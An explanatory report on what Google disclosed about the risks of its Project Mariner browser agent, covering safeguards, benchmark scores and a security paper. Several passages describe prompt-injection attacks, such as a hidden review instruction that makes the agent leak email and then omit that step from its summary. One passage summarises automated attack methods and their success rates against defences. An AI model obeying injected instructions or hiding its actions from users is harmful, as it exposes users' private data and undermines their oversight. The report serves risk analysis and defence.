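# What Google Disclosed About Project Mariner's Risks, December 2024 to May 2026

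## What Project Mariner did and what a safety disclosure can tell a user

Project Mariner was a browser agent from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A browser agent is software in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and scrolls to complete a user's task. In one demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page, the agent takes details from a résumé and looks for matching vacancies on a jobs site. In another, it finds a recent furniture order in an email inbox, then looks for someone to assemble the piece on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. In a third, it takes a family recipe from Google Drive and adds the missing ingredients to a cart on the grocery site Instacart. In all three, the agent carries information from somewhere private to an outside website, which makes it useful but also creates much of the risk.

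Google widened access to Mariner in stages. It announced the agent in December 2024 in Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, a blog post from its chief executive and the leaders of Google DeepMind. Trusted testers, whom Google had selected to try the product before wider release, could run it as an extension to the Chrome browser. In May 2025, *Introducing Google AI Ultra*, by Google vice president Ben-Yair (2025), included Mariner in the company's new top consumer subscription. The agent's browser also moved to virtual machines, which are simulated computers on Google's servers. Later that year, Google released a specialised model with Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). This gave developers the underlying capability through the Gemini API, the paid interface for building products on Google's models. Google closed Mariner in May 2026; APH Networks' *Google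 Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) quotes the dated notice on Mariner's landing page.

| Date | Who had access | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Trusted testers | Experimental Chrome extension |
| 20 May 2025 | US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, at $249.99 a month | Dashboard for up to 10 simultaneous tasks |
| 7 October 2025 | Developers, in public preview | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, through the Gemini API |
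| 4 May 2026 | Nobody: Google closed Mariner | Gemini Agent as the suggested replacement; API access continued |

The version for developers continued after the consumer product ended. In January 2026, Google added computer use, the ability to operate a screen interface from screenshots, to two Gemini 3 models. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced it that June as a built-in tool of the main Flash model. *Gemini Computer Use Is Generally Available* (Digital Matters, 2026) dates its general release to 30 October.

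These groups needed different safety information. A trusted tester has agreed to try unfinished software. An Ultra subscriber has bought a bundle that also includes YouTube Premium and 30 terabytes of storage, and may open the agent with no particular interest in its weaknesses. A developer builds products for their own customers, who may never see a Google page.

### How the agent bought a pair of shoes

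Suppose a user types: find running shoes in size 9 for under $50 and buy them. The agent starts with no map of the shop's website. It works in a loop, which Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, set out in general form and which Google DeepMind described for its own model:

1. The software captures the current page, here the shop's home page, as a screenshot.
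2. It sends the screenshot to the model, along with the user's request and a history of recent actions.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click on the search box.
4. The software carries out the click in the browser.
5. The software captures the changed page, and the loop begins again.

On the next pass the agent might type "running shoes", and on later passes it might set a price filter, choose a size, and go through the checkout. The loop ends when the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety check stops it.

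Each individual action is very small. Google's *Computer use* documentation for developers, as of late 2026, describes a model that gives a click as a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the developer's code scales to the real screen. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the point (450, 120) lands 648 pixels across and 108 down. The model's reply may also include a safety decision, in which an internal Google system classifies the action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's approval. A click on the "Buy" button should need approval and produce a confirmation request, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to approve the action before taking it.

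Google wrote that account for people building their own agents, while Mariner's subscribers saw only a finished product. The account is still a fair guide to Mariner, because Google DeepMind stated that versions of the 2.5 model had powered it, and Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) describes the same process of frequent screenshots followed by clicks and typing. Mariner also took in the text, code and forms on a page.

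Two features of the loop make it hard to secure. The model receives the user's request and the shop's page together, so its input mixes the user's words with a stranger's. And the fourth step changes something outside the agent, often before anyone has looked at what the model proposed in the third.

### Four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind named three risks of agents that control computers: intentional misuse by users, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams on the web. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) had used much the same headings for its browser agent, Operator. Exposure of personal data deserves its own heading, because an agent can give data away even when there is no attacker and it is doing roughly what the user asked.

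Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make the agent act against its user. A dishonest seller could plant a line among the shoe reviews telling any AI agent to open the user's email and paste the latest message into the review form. A human shopper would scroll past the line, but a model that processes the review may follow it as an order. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier research in which such attacks took files from a user's machine and leaked login details. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

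An agent can make a harmful mistake without an attacker's involvement. heise online's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use*, a news report on the developers' model, gives the example of an agent buying 100 pairs of socks in the wrong size. How much such an error matters depends on how easily the user can reverse it. Removing the wrong shoes from a cart takes one click, but returning a paid order takes a week and perhaps a fee, and nobody can recall an email sent to the wrong person. An agent should therefore ask for confirmation just before steps that are hard to undo, such as payment.

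Ukani and colleagues tested how agents handle personal data by building an online shoe shop that hides the price of one pair until the visitor enters an email address. An agent told to find the cheapest shoes has a reason to enter the user's address, and the user may never learn that it did. The developer also receives data. A screenshot of a checkout page can contain the user's name and home address, and the software must send that screenshot to the model for the agent to continue.

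In misuse, the user is the source of the harm. For example, a user could have the agent open dozens of accounts at the shoe shop and post a false review from each. In a May addendum on a newer model for Operator, OpenAI (2025) reported testing whether the model refused illicit activities, prohibited financial activities and searches for sensitive personal data. Google DeepMind includes bypassing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, among its examples of actions for developers to guard against.

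A safeguard can work well against one of these risks and barely help against another. A confirmation request can stop a mistaken purchase and may stop one that an attacker set up. OpenAI credited confirmations with mitigating most of the risk that its agent would give out private data by accident. But confirmations do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because the person approving the action is the one who wants the harm. A company that mentions only confirmations hasn't told users how it deals with misuse.

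### Where a company can disclose the risks

A blog post has the widest audience, including journalists, and most people who read it do so on launch day. It usually describes the product, gives a performance score or two and includes a short passage on safety. A product page is for people deciding whether to try or buy the product, and it stays up after the launch coverage ends. Mariner's page consists mainly of demonstrations, with one sentence of general commitment under the heading "Safety".

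People who already have the product turn to the help page, generally to learn how to operate it. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* begins with instructions for starting, pausing and sharing tasks, and covers the safeguards and their limits at the very end, after the section on sending feedback. A subscriber who only wanted to start a task could easily stop reading before then. A privacy notice is a legal text on what data a company collects, what it does with them and what choices the user has. It applies to every user, though a large share of the people who read it carefully are probably lawyers, regulators and privacy researchers. It is relevant to the exposure of personal data, but hardly at all to the other three risks.

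Developer documentation gives programmers code samples, settings and recommended practices. The recommendations are important for an agent because the programmer has to build part of the protection. Google advises developers to run the agent in an isolated environment, and it relies on their code to stop when the safety system blocks an action. Digital Matters describes Google's safety model as dependent on the developer's code. If a developer skips that work, the customer can't tell from Google's pages.

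Model cards and system cards are technical documents, mainly for researchers, security teams and regulators. A model card covers one model's uses, limits and test results. A system card is a safety report on a whole product, including its model, tools and safeguards. The difference matters for browser agents. OpenAI tested how well the model behind its agent, Operator, resisted prompt injection by itself, but Operator's primary defence was a separate monitor that examined the screen and paused the agent when something looked suspicious. Testing the model alone doesn't measure how well the model and monitor together protect the user.

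None of these formats was designed for agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed public information on 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They list a dozen ways of documenting AI systems, from datasheets to safety cases, but know of nothing comparable for agents except the cards in their own index and its predecessor. They found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents, and no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in the index's safety fields. They did not test the agents, so the survey measures openness rather than safety.

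### Five questions

In the absence of an agreed format, a comparison of Google's documents needs some fixed yardstick. The five questions here are this reference's own and not an official standard:

1. Does the company name the risk?
2. Does it describe the safeguard?
3. Does it say how often the safeguard fails?
4. Does it say who tested it?
5. Does it tell the user what to do?

The first two questions are easy to answer. A user who knows that shoe reviews can contain instructions for the agent, and that the agent should pause before paying, at least knows what to look out for and can notice when the agent does not pause.

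Companies have more reason to avoid the third. OpenAI reported in its May 2025 addendum that the newer Operator model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases in its evaluation, including all the financial transactions. From this a reader can work out that the model went ahead without asking in about six cases in a hundred, none of them financial transactions. A warning that an agent "may not always ask" is honest, but it would be equally true of a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand times and one that fails half the time.

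The fourth question matters because a developer that tests its own product chooses both the attacks and the pass mark. OpenAI's January 2025 system card covered external red teaming, in which people from outside the company attack a system to find its faults. Other researchers have asked similar questions about Mariner. The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry, which dates from when the agent was still behind a waitlist, lists scores on two capability benchmarks, but "None" for safety evaluations by the developer and "None" for publicly reported outside red teaming.

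The fifth question concerns advice to the user, which can be vague or exact. "Supervise the agent closely" is hard to follow when ten tasks are running at once. A disclosure can more specifically tell users to type passwords and card numbers themselves, using Mariner's "take over" mode, in which the user operates the browser directly. Such advice is useful even to someone who has never heard of prompt injection.

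All five questions concern what a company published, not what it did. Google may have tested Mariner thoroughly without publishing the results, so a "no" to the third or fourth question does not show that it failed to test. A single document does not have to answer all five questions, since a blog post can link to a system card. The answers only need to have been available somewhere to a person with access at a given stage. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a working attack but a weaker reason to withhold failure rates, because a developer can publish the rates without the attacks. OpenAI's addendum does this for prompt injection.

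## December 2024: the announcement to trusted testers

Google announced Mariner on 11 December 2024 in a long blog post by Pichai introducing Gemini 2.0, a new family of AI models. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote the part about Mariner. They gave it five short paragraphs, between a phone assistant called Project Astra and a coding agent called Jules. Those paragraphs include two limits on the agent's behaviour. The other safety statements come near the end of the post, in a passage on responsible development that covers Gemini 2.0 and all the prototypes.

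Google had shared the agent with only a small number of outside testers and had announced no plan for a wider release, though Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* notes that an early version had briefly appeared in the Chrome Web Store in November. In the launch video, Jaclyn Konzelmann, a Google product manager, had the agent look up contact details for four outdoor companies, which took close to 12 minutes. She had to word her request carefully, telling the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it.

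### One tab, in full view

The December version ran as an extension in the user's Chrome browser. It could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, the one the user was viewing. MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* gives the example of a browser with five tabs open, where the agent can act in only one. Google told reporters that it chose this restriction so that users could watch the agent work. The extension also showed a log of the agent's steps, and users could stop the agent partway through.

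Google described this safeguard more exactly than any other in the post, and a tester could check it in a minute by switching tabs. It also helps against several risks, as long as the user is watching the screen. They can catch the wrong shoe size going into the cart, or notice that the agent has left the shop and opened an email inbox for no obvious reason.

But confining the agent to the active tab restricts where it works much more than what it can reach. Tom's Guide's *Google reveals Project Mariner* describes an agent that moves across multiple websites during a task. A malicious instruction in a shoe review could therefore still send it from the shop to the user's webmail within that tab. Since the extension ran in the user's everyday browser, the user might well already be logged in to their webmail.

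The limit also required a lot of patience from users, who might wait twelve minutes for the agent to look up four email addresses. In BGR's *Google's new Gemini AI agents look amazing, but Project Mariner worries me* (2024), Chris Smith was glad that the agent couldn't browse in the background without his knowledge. He also called this a downside, because he wanted an agent to do research while he did something else. Google dropped the active-tab limit in May 2025, when it moved Mariner's browsers to virtual machines.

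### Who presses "Buy"

The other limit in Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's product description is that Mariner asks for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something". Buying is their only example, and "certain" suggests that the agent takes some sensitive actions without asking. Testers could not tell from this whether it would ask before sending an email, deleting a file or submitting a job application, which can be harder to undo than a purchase.

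The blog post and The New York Times describe the one example, a purchase, differently. In the blog post, the agent asks first and then, presumably, buys. According to the Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Google unveils AI agent that can use websites on its own*, the agent can fill a cart with groceries, but the user must buy them. Konzelmann told the Times that Google designed Mariner for use "with a human in the loop".

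Requiring the agent to ask before buying is a different safeguard from preventing it from buying at all, because the first depends on the agent recognising that the next click is a purchase. A dishonest shop could label its payment button "Continue" and hope that the agent misses it, but the label would make no difference if the agent could not buy.

Google told the technology news site TechCrunch that it had also barred the agent from entering card details, accepting cookies and agreeing to terms of service. These limits may explain the discrepancy. If a shop has no card on file for the user, the agent has to hand control back to the user at the payment form, which fits the account in The New York Times. If the shop has stored the card, one click may be enough to complete the order, and the confirmation request protects the user. This explanation is a guess, since Google did not reconcile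 the two accounts in the post.

All three barred actions commit the user to something, whether a payment, tracking by a website, or a contract. A ban is also easier to understand than a promise to ask about "certain" actions, and a user can notice when the agent breaks it. It is odd, then, that Google left the bans out of its own announcement. The day after the launch, Smith wrote that he would want the agent to reject cookies whenever it opened a new page. He had read Google's post closely enough to quote it at length, but the post didn't mention that Google already had a rule about cookies.

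### "Working to ensure" and "prevents"

Google named prompt injection in December 2024 and plainly explained the danger of malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents or websites. But it described the defence inconsistently. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that "we're working to ensure the model learns to prioritize user instructions" over injected ones, then described the protection as already in effect: "This prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts".

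The second sentence describes a result, in the present tense and without qualification, but "this" can only refer to the work that the first sentence describes as unfinished. The two sentences cannot both be right as written. If the model is still learning to put the user first, it will sometimes fail to do so and leave the user exposed.

Read charitably, "prevents" describes the purpose of the training, though "is meant to prevent" would have been more careful. Journalists seem to have read it that way. 9to5Google reported that Google was designing the agent to identify malicious instructions, and Smith described tools that Google was still building. But a reader who remembered only the second sentence would believe that the problem was solved. A tester who believed this would have no reason to take precautions, such as trying the agent with a spare email account.

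To support the stronger claim, Google would have needed to attack the agent and count the failures. A later paper from its own researchers shows how this can work. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe tests on Gemini 2.0 models, the family on which Google built the first version of Mariner. A typical case runs as follows:

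1. The user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails.
2. The model retrieves the emails. One of them comes from the attacker and contains a hidden instruction.
3. The model's input now holds the request, the user's private information and the attacker's text.
4. An automatic grader checks the model's next action. It records 1 if the action would send the private information to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

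The average of those scores is the attack success rate. In a hypothetical test where 40 of 500 attacks succeeded, the rate would be 8%. Any rate above zero contradicts "prevents", and even a rate of zero would cover only the attacks the testers tried.

Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker made small changes to get around them. Google DeepMind's security team warned in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, that testing against fixed attacks alone gives "a false sense of security". The team also reported that training Gemini on examples of injected instructions had significantly lowered the attack success rate. The December post described the same general approach, so Google had good reason to think it would help. Yet the team added that "no model is completely immune"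 and described its goal as making attacks harder and more expensive.

It is fair to judge the December post against findings from the following May because most of them were not new. Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve this kind of weakness, citing studies from 2015 to 2022. They also write that their test set-up mirrors early internal testing at Google. The company may well have had some attack results when it announced Mariner, though the paper does not date that testing.

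None of this evidence comes from tests of Mariner itself. Shi and colleagues attacked the models directly, in a controlled setting where the model could call tools such as an email service, and they note that products built on Gemini have further protections. An agent that reads whole web pages also takes in far more text from strangers than one that summarises an inbox. The December post contains no attack results for Mariner or its underlying model, so it supports only the weaker of its two claims, that Google was training the model to resist prompt injection.

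### A committee and a promise of assessments

The remaining safety statements describe Google's process for Gemini 2.0 and its prototypes in general. The post says the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee, a "longstanding internal review group", had helped identify and understand potential risks. It describes Google's approach as "exploratory and gradual", and says this included safety training, work with trusted testers and external experts, and "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations".

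Google did not publish what its internal committee concluded about Mariner, or whether the committee changed anything. Such a committee can delay a launch or demand a safeguard, and it might ask for rules like the bans on card details and terms of service. Google also did not publish what the assessments found or whether they led to changes. "Extensive" could describe months of attacks on the agent in a browser, or standard tests of the Gemini 2.0 model that hardly involved Mariner. Google did not give the external experts' names or affiliations, and it is unclear which of the prototypes they saw.

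Google gave slightly more detail about its methods. It said it used Gemini 2.0 to help with red teaming, and that the system could now generate safety tests and training data automatically, where earlier versions had only detected risks. It also planned to keep evaluating and training the model on images and audio, which is relevant to an agent that works from pictures of the screen. Both methods could plausibly find more faults, but testers could not learn from these descriptions how many faults Google had found in Mariner or how many remained.

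Privacy is the largest omission. In the same list, Google told users of Project Astra, the phone assistant, that they could easily delete their sessions and that it was exploring ways to keep them from accidentally sharing sensitive information. It offered nothing similar for Mariner, which could read whatever was on the user's screen. This was Smith's main complaint. He wanted to know whether the agent's work happened on his computer or on Google's servers, and whether Google would add his browsing to the profile it uses for advertising. He expected Google to answer that its existing privacy rules for Gemini applied, which he thought would not be good enough for software that browses on a person's behalf.

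The announcement also does not mention deliberate misuse by the user. Its passage on prompt injection uses the word "misuse" to mean misuse by the outsider who planted the instructions.

### What 83.5% measures

The blog post gives one test result for Mariner, a score of 83.5% on the WebVoyager benchmark. Google described this score as state of the art. *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced the benchmark together with an agent of the same name. Agents have to complete tasks on 15 popular live websites, whereas earlier tests had often used simplified copies. An AI model, GPT-4V, judges whether the agent succeeded. The original agent scored 59.1%, so Mariner's result was a large improvement in less than a year.

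The full benchmark has 643 tasks, according to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer agent. If Google used all of them, Mariner completed about 537 and failed about 106, or roughly one in six. This is consistent with Google's admission in the post that the agent was slow and "not always accurate". Konzelmann also told The New York Times, "Is it always accurate? Not yet".

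The score is less precise than it appears. In the original work, GPT-4V agreed with human judges 85.3% of the time, so about one verdict in seven was open to dispute. Because live websites change, about 48 of the tasks were no longer possible by 2026, and around 50 others needed new dates. Researchers also run the test differently. *Surfer 2* (2025), which tested another agent, used 590 tasks, took a majority vote of three AI judgements, and sent every task that depended on Google to Bing because of problems with blocked access. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the benchmark, found ambiguous tasks and enough variation in how people run them to hinder meaningful comparison. Google did not state in its announcement how many tasks it had used or who had judged the results.

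The AI Agent Index entry on Mariner gives a different WebVoyager score, 90.5%, alongside 84% on ScreenSpot, a test of how well a model understands what is on a screen. Educative's *What is Google's Project Mariner?* gives the same ScreenSpot score but 83.5% for WebVoyager, citing Google DeepMind's product page. The two WebVoyager scores most likely come from different set-ups. Google specified that 83.5% came from a "single agent setup", which suggests there were others, and a system that runs several agents or tries several routes through a task would probably score higher. This is an inference, because the Index entry gives no method for the 90.5%. The lower figure is safer to quote because Google published it with at least some description of the conditions.

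Neither figure measures safety. *Surfer 2* sorts the tasks into finding information, comparing things and navigating websites. None of them includes hostile instructions planted to test the agent. Tasks like these also give it little reason to buy anything, so they hardly test whether it asks for confirmation when it should.

The scoring would miss a good deal of harm. Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest running shoes, obeys a hidden instruction to copy the user's latest email into a review form, and then returns the right price. The judge scores whether the agent completed the task, so this run would pass. In the *Surfer 2* version, the judge receives only the last five screenshots, which might not show the detour. The scoring also doesn't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An agent that gives up and an agent that books the wrong flight both score zero, although only the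 second has cost the user money.

A higher score could even come with greater risk. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, because an injected instruction is one more instruction to follow. By June 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's WebVoyager leaderboard, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 99.19%. That score leaves very little room for improvement on these tasks, but it doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction would succeed against the agent.

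### How an outside index recorded the launch

Within weeks of the announcement, researchers outside Google tried to record what was publicly known about Mariner. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) documented 67 agents as they stood on 31 December 2024, with 33 fields of information for each. It normally included only agents available as products or as open-source software, with an exception for Mariner and a few other systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

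The entry on Mariner is bleak. It can be compared with the blog post, which Google had published 20 days before the cut-off.

| Field | Entry in the AI Agent Index | Google's blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "Unavailable" | A description of the product, with no technical document |
| Controls and guardrails | "Unknown" | Active-tab limit, confirmation before some sensitive actions, training against prompt injection |
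| Safety evaluations by the developer | "None" | A general statement that evaluations were under way, with no results |
| Outside red teaming | "None" | A mention of external experts, with no names or findings |

The entry is wrong to list guardrails as "Unknown". Casper and colleagues used "None" or "Unknown" where they found no information, but the post described the active-tab limit and the confirmation requests. The researchers may have worked mainly from Google DeepMind's product page, which the entry cites for another field. They also sent every draft entry to the agent's developer for correction, and 36% of developers replied. Either Google did not respond, or the researchers kept "Unknown" after it did.

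The two entries of "None" are easier to defend. Entries in the safety evaluations field should include results, and Google had given none, though its promise of "extensive" assessments arguably deserved a mention there. For outside red teaming, a reference to unnamed experts is not enough to count as a report of what they did.

Mariner was not unusual in this. Casper and colleagues found public information on internal safety evaluations for only 5 of the 67 agents, and on external ones for 6. But 47 of the agents had some documentation, so Mariner was behind most of the field there. Part of the reason is surely that Mariner was an unreleased prototype with a waiting list, and a company has less to explain to a few chosen testers than to the public. Those testers could also ask Google questions directly, and may have received instructions that nobody outside the programme saw.

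## May 2025: the launch for paying subscribers

Google began selling access to Mariner on 20 May 2025, at I/O, its annual developer conference. The agent was available only with a US subscription to Google AI Ultra. New customers paid half of the $249.99 monthly price for their first three months, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025).

The agent had changed a good deal since December. In *Google I/O 2025*, the edited text of his keynote, Pichai (2025) described new multitasking abilities and a method called "teach and repeat", which lets the agent reuse a task the user has demonstrated. Google's blog post *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* reported that the agent could handle up to ten tasks at once, including bookings and purchases.

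Google had also moved the agent's browser from the user's computer to virtual machines. Google DeepMind says so on Mariner's product page, but neither the keynote nor that blog post mentions it. On launch day, Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) reported that the agent could move the user's mouse cursor. That was true of the December extension, but the new agent worked on a machine in one of Google's data centres.

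### From the user's browser to Google's servers

Jaclyn Konzelmann, the product manager who had demonstrated the first version, explained the move a week later on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Google I/O Afterparty*. She said testers at first enjoyed watching the agent take over the mouse, but then wanted their browser back to do their own work. Running the agent on a virtual machine let the user and the agent work at the same time.

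A companion extension still connected the two browsers. Konzelmann gave the example of a user who has a chicken recipe open and wants the ingredients in an Instacart cart. The user selects the recipe's tab, and the agent opens the same site in its own browser and continues from there. The extension can see every tab the user has open so that it can offer that choice. Konzelmann did not specify whether it sees only the pages' names and addresses or also their contents, which would matter if another tab showed a bank statement, for example.

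The redesign removed the active-tab limit, the first safeguard Google had described for Mariner. The agent could now work in browsers the user never looked at.

The virtual machine has security benefits. If the agent downloads a malicious file, it is saved on Google's machine, away from the user's photos and saved passwords. The new browser also presumably starts without the user's existing logins. In December, a malicious instruction in a shoe review could have sent the agent to a webmail account that was already open, but on a fresh virtual machine the same instruction should lead only to a login page.

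This second benefit lasts only until the user signs in to an account. Two of the three demonstrations on Google DeepMind's product page need a private account, one for email and the other for Google Drive. Once the user has logged in to their email on the virtual machine, an injected instruction can reach the inbox much as it could before. The virtual machine protects the user's computer, but it doesn't make an email sent by the agent any easier to recall.

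Chris Smith had asked in December whether the agent did its work on his computer or on Google's servers. From May, the browsing itself happened on Google's servers, so users had more reason to worry about how much Google could see.

### Ten tasks and one person watching

Konzelmann told Sequoia Capital that users could still open a full-screen view of a task, pause it or take it over, and she called this kind of oversight "still very important". But in her own example of using Mariner, she didn't watch it work. She came home from an errand, gave it three tasks and went back to the document she was writing, and she liked having the tasks off her mind.

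A user who runs ten tasks at once could miss most of what the agent does. Mariner's December demonstration took close to 12 minutes. Ten tasks of that length, run side by side, would fit about two hours of work into 12 minutes. A user who watched one full-screen view at a time, without a break, would see a tenth of it.

Konzelmann said that testers wanted to check the result at the end instead. The first version had saved the entire conversation for each task, which could get very long, and testers asked for a summary of what the agent had done. Checking at the end is sensible for errors the user can still undo, such as the wrong flour in a grocery cart, but it is too late for a payment or an email. A summary is also only as reliable as the model that writes it. If a hidden instruction has led the agent to copy a private message, the same instruction could make it omit that step from the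 summary. Screen captures are better evidence, and Google's help page describes a playback of each task, but replaying ten tasks would take up much of the time the agent had saved.

A small calculation shows how likely it is that there will be something to find. Suppose each task succeeds 83.5% of the time, which was Mariner's WebVoyager score in December, and that the tasks are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that all ten succeed is:

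0.835 × 0.835 × ... (ten times) = 0.835¹⁰ ≈ 0.165

So all ten tasks would succeed about 16% of the time. Each batch would average between one and two failures, with about an even chance of two or more. For a 90% chance of a perfect batch, the agent would have to succeed at nearly 99% of individual tasks.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for the May version. The score came from an earlier model, and Konzelmann said the agent had made "really big gains" since December. The tasks are probably not independent either. If the model often fails on a certain kind of date picker, it may fail at three bookings in the same batch. Such clustering would raise the share of perfect batches above 16% without changing the average number of failures.

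Confirmation requests matter much more when the user isn't watching. In December they were a second safeguard, after a person looking at the screen. A user who returns to a batch of ten tasks and finds four paused has to approve or reject each one without having seen how the agent got there, and could easily approve all four.

Google did not discuss this tradeoff in the keynote, the list of announcements, its blog posts on the assistant and on Gemini 2.5, or the product page. Konzelmann came closest, but she presented the move as a response to testers who wanted their browsers back and did not mention its security benefits. The omission is a little strange, because there is a good security case for virtual machines. Google could have made that case and added that users would now have to choose which tasks to watch.

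### Teaching the agent a task

Pichai described "teach and repeat" in one sentence, saying that the user shows the agent a task once and it learns plans for similar tasks. According to Google's help page, the user records a browser window while performing the task and talking through it. Mariner then turns the recording into a list of steps, which the user can edit before running the task on a virtual machine.

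For example, a runner who buys the same shoes every six months could record themselves opening the shop's site, searching for the model, choosing size 9 and paying. Six months later, they could run the saved task again.

The list of steps could work as a safeguard, although Google DeepMind promoted the feature as a way to save time. A user who types a request has to trust the agent to plan well, but a user who has the list can read the plan before the agent acts. They could also delete the last step and make the payment themselves.

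The feature also creates some risks. A recording can capture a home address or an order history. A mistake in the saved steps will recur each time the task runs, and it may go unnoticed because the task needs minimal input from the user. A fixed plan also doesn't stop prompt injection, because the pages can change between runs. If someone plants a review containing malicious instructions after the user has approved the steps, the review still goes into the model's input.

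At launch, Google did not say in the keynote or on the product page whether demonstrating a purchase counts as permission to repeat it. Asking for confirmation every time would make a saved task less convenient, but without confirmation the agent could buy the shoes at twice the old price.

### What the launch material told subscribers about risk

In the keynote, Pichai described agents as systems that act "on your behalf and under your control". He did not explain what control means when ten agents are working at once. In its post on the universal assistant, Google called safety and responsibility central to its work and mentioned a research project on the ethics of AI assistants. That paragraph is in the section on Project Astra, the phone assistant. The next section, on Mariner, contains no safety information.

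Google's clearest security claim that day was about its models. In *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post on updates to the model family, Google announced much better protection against prompt injection and called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". The claim is about "tool use", which in the research behind it meant functions for email and calendars. Readers could easily conclude that Google had measured the improvement on Mariner, because the claim comes directly after a paragraph on bringing Mariner's computer use to developers, and the two are also next to each other in the list of 100 announcements.

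The same post shows that Google was willing to delay a release for safety reasons. It was giving Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, to trusted testers first while it ran more safety evaluations and consulted experts. Trusted testers had already used Mariner for five months, but Konzelmann's account of their contribution covers only usefulness, and Google did not report what they had learned about risk.

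Google DeepMind devotes one sentence of the product page to safety, recognising its responsibility and aiming "to prioritize safety and security in all our efforts". The same sentence appears on its *Project Astra* page, so it is not specific to browser agents. The rest of Mariner's page has more useful information, including that the agent outlines its reasoning and that the user can stop it or take over.

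This wording comes from a copy of the page stored in January 2026. The launch version may have been different, but it was probably similar. The stored copy still describes computer use as "coming to the Gemini API", three months after developers had received it, which suggests that Google had barely changed the page since the launch. At least one phrase had changed since the testing period. The AI Agent Index recorded Mariner's slogan in December as exploring human-agent interaction "starting with your browser", and *Introducing Gemini 2.5*, an older version of Google DeepMind's home page, has the same words. By May the slogan ended "starting with browsers", which was more accurate because the browser was no longer the user's own.

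The launch material gave subscribers less safety information about Mariner than trusted testers had received in December. In its post that month, Google had explained that malicious instructions could be hidden in emails, documents or websites, and had promised that Mariner would ask for confirmation before purchases. Google connected neither point to Mariner in the May keynote, the list, the two blog posts or the product page.

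It also became less clear whether Mariner or the user would complete a purchase. In the assistant post, Google listed buying things among the agent's abilities. In a launch demonstration that Android Authority described, the user asks Mariner to find a family goulash recipe and "buy the items I need on Instacart". The product page describes what appears to be the same demonstration as adding the missing ingredients to a cart. A subscriber could reasonably expect the agent either to pay for the groceries or to stop at the checkout.

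The technical documents were about models. Google's Gemini 2.5 post directs readers to updated model cards for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash but names no equivalent document for Mariner. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report published in July, introduces the family as built for "a new era of agentic systems". Its example in the introduction is Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which the model plays a video game. The report also covers tests of 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, including helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks and deceiving its developers. A model could pass all of these tests and still follow a hidden instruction in a shoe review.

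### The security paper published the same day

On 20 May, Google DeepMind published detailed attack results in the paper by Shi and colleagues on defending Gemini and in a short accompanying post. The paper was by far the most informative safety document released that day, but neither it nor the post names Mariner.

Shi and colleagues gave Gemini access to a simulated email account and calendar, then tried to make it leak a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. In the email version, the user has mentioned this information earlier in the conversation, and an injected email tells the model to send it to the attacker. In the calendar version, the attacker shares an event with the user, and the model has to copy the information into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. Each attack message had to work on 500 conversations that the attacker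 had never seen.

Software wrote the attack messages, using three main methods:

- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has an attacking model write many versions of a message in ordinary language, try them on Gemini and develop the ones that come closest to working.
- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to write messages and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to comply.
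- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request and adds strings of random text, keeping any that make Gemini more likely to obey.

At least one attack method succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of conversations in every setting. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0. One of them, spotlighting, inserts special markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust what lies between them. Actor-Critic messages written without knowledge of this defence succeeded 18% of the time, but the rate rose to 82% when the attacker could practise against it. Two other defences worked much better. The first adds a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The best attack against it succeeded 10.8% of the time. The second gives a separate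 model the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, without the attacker's text, and asks whether the action makes sense. No attack against it succeeded more than 3% of the time.

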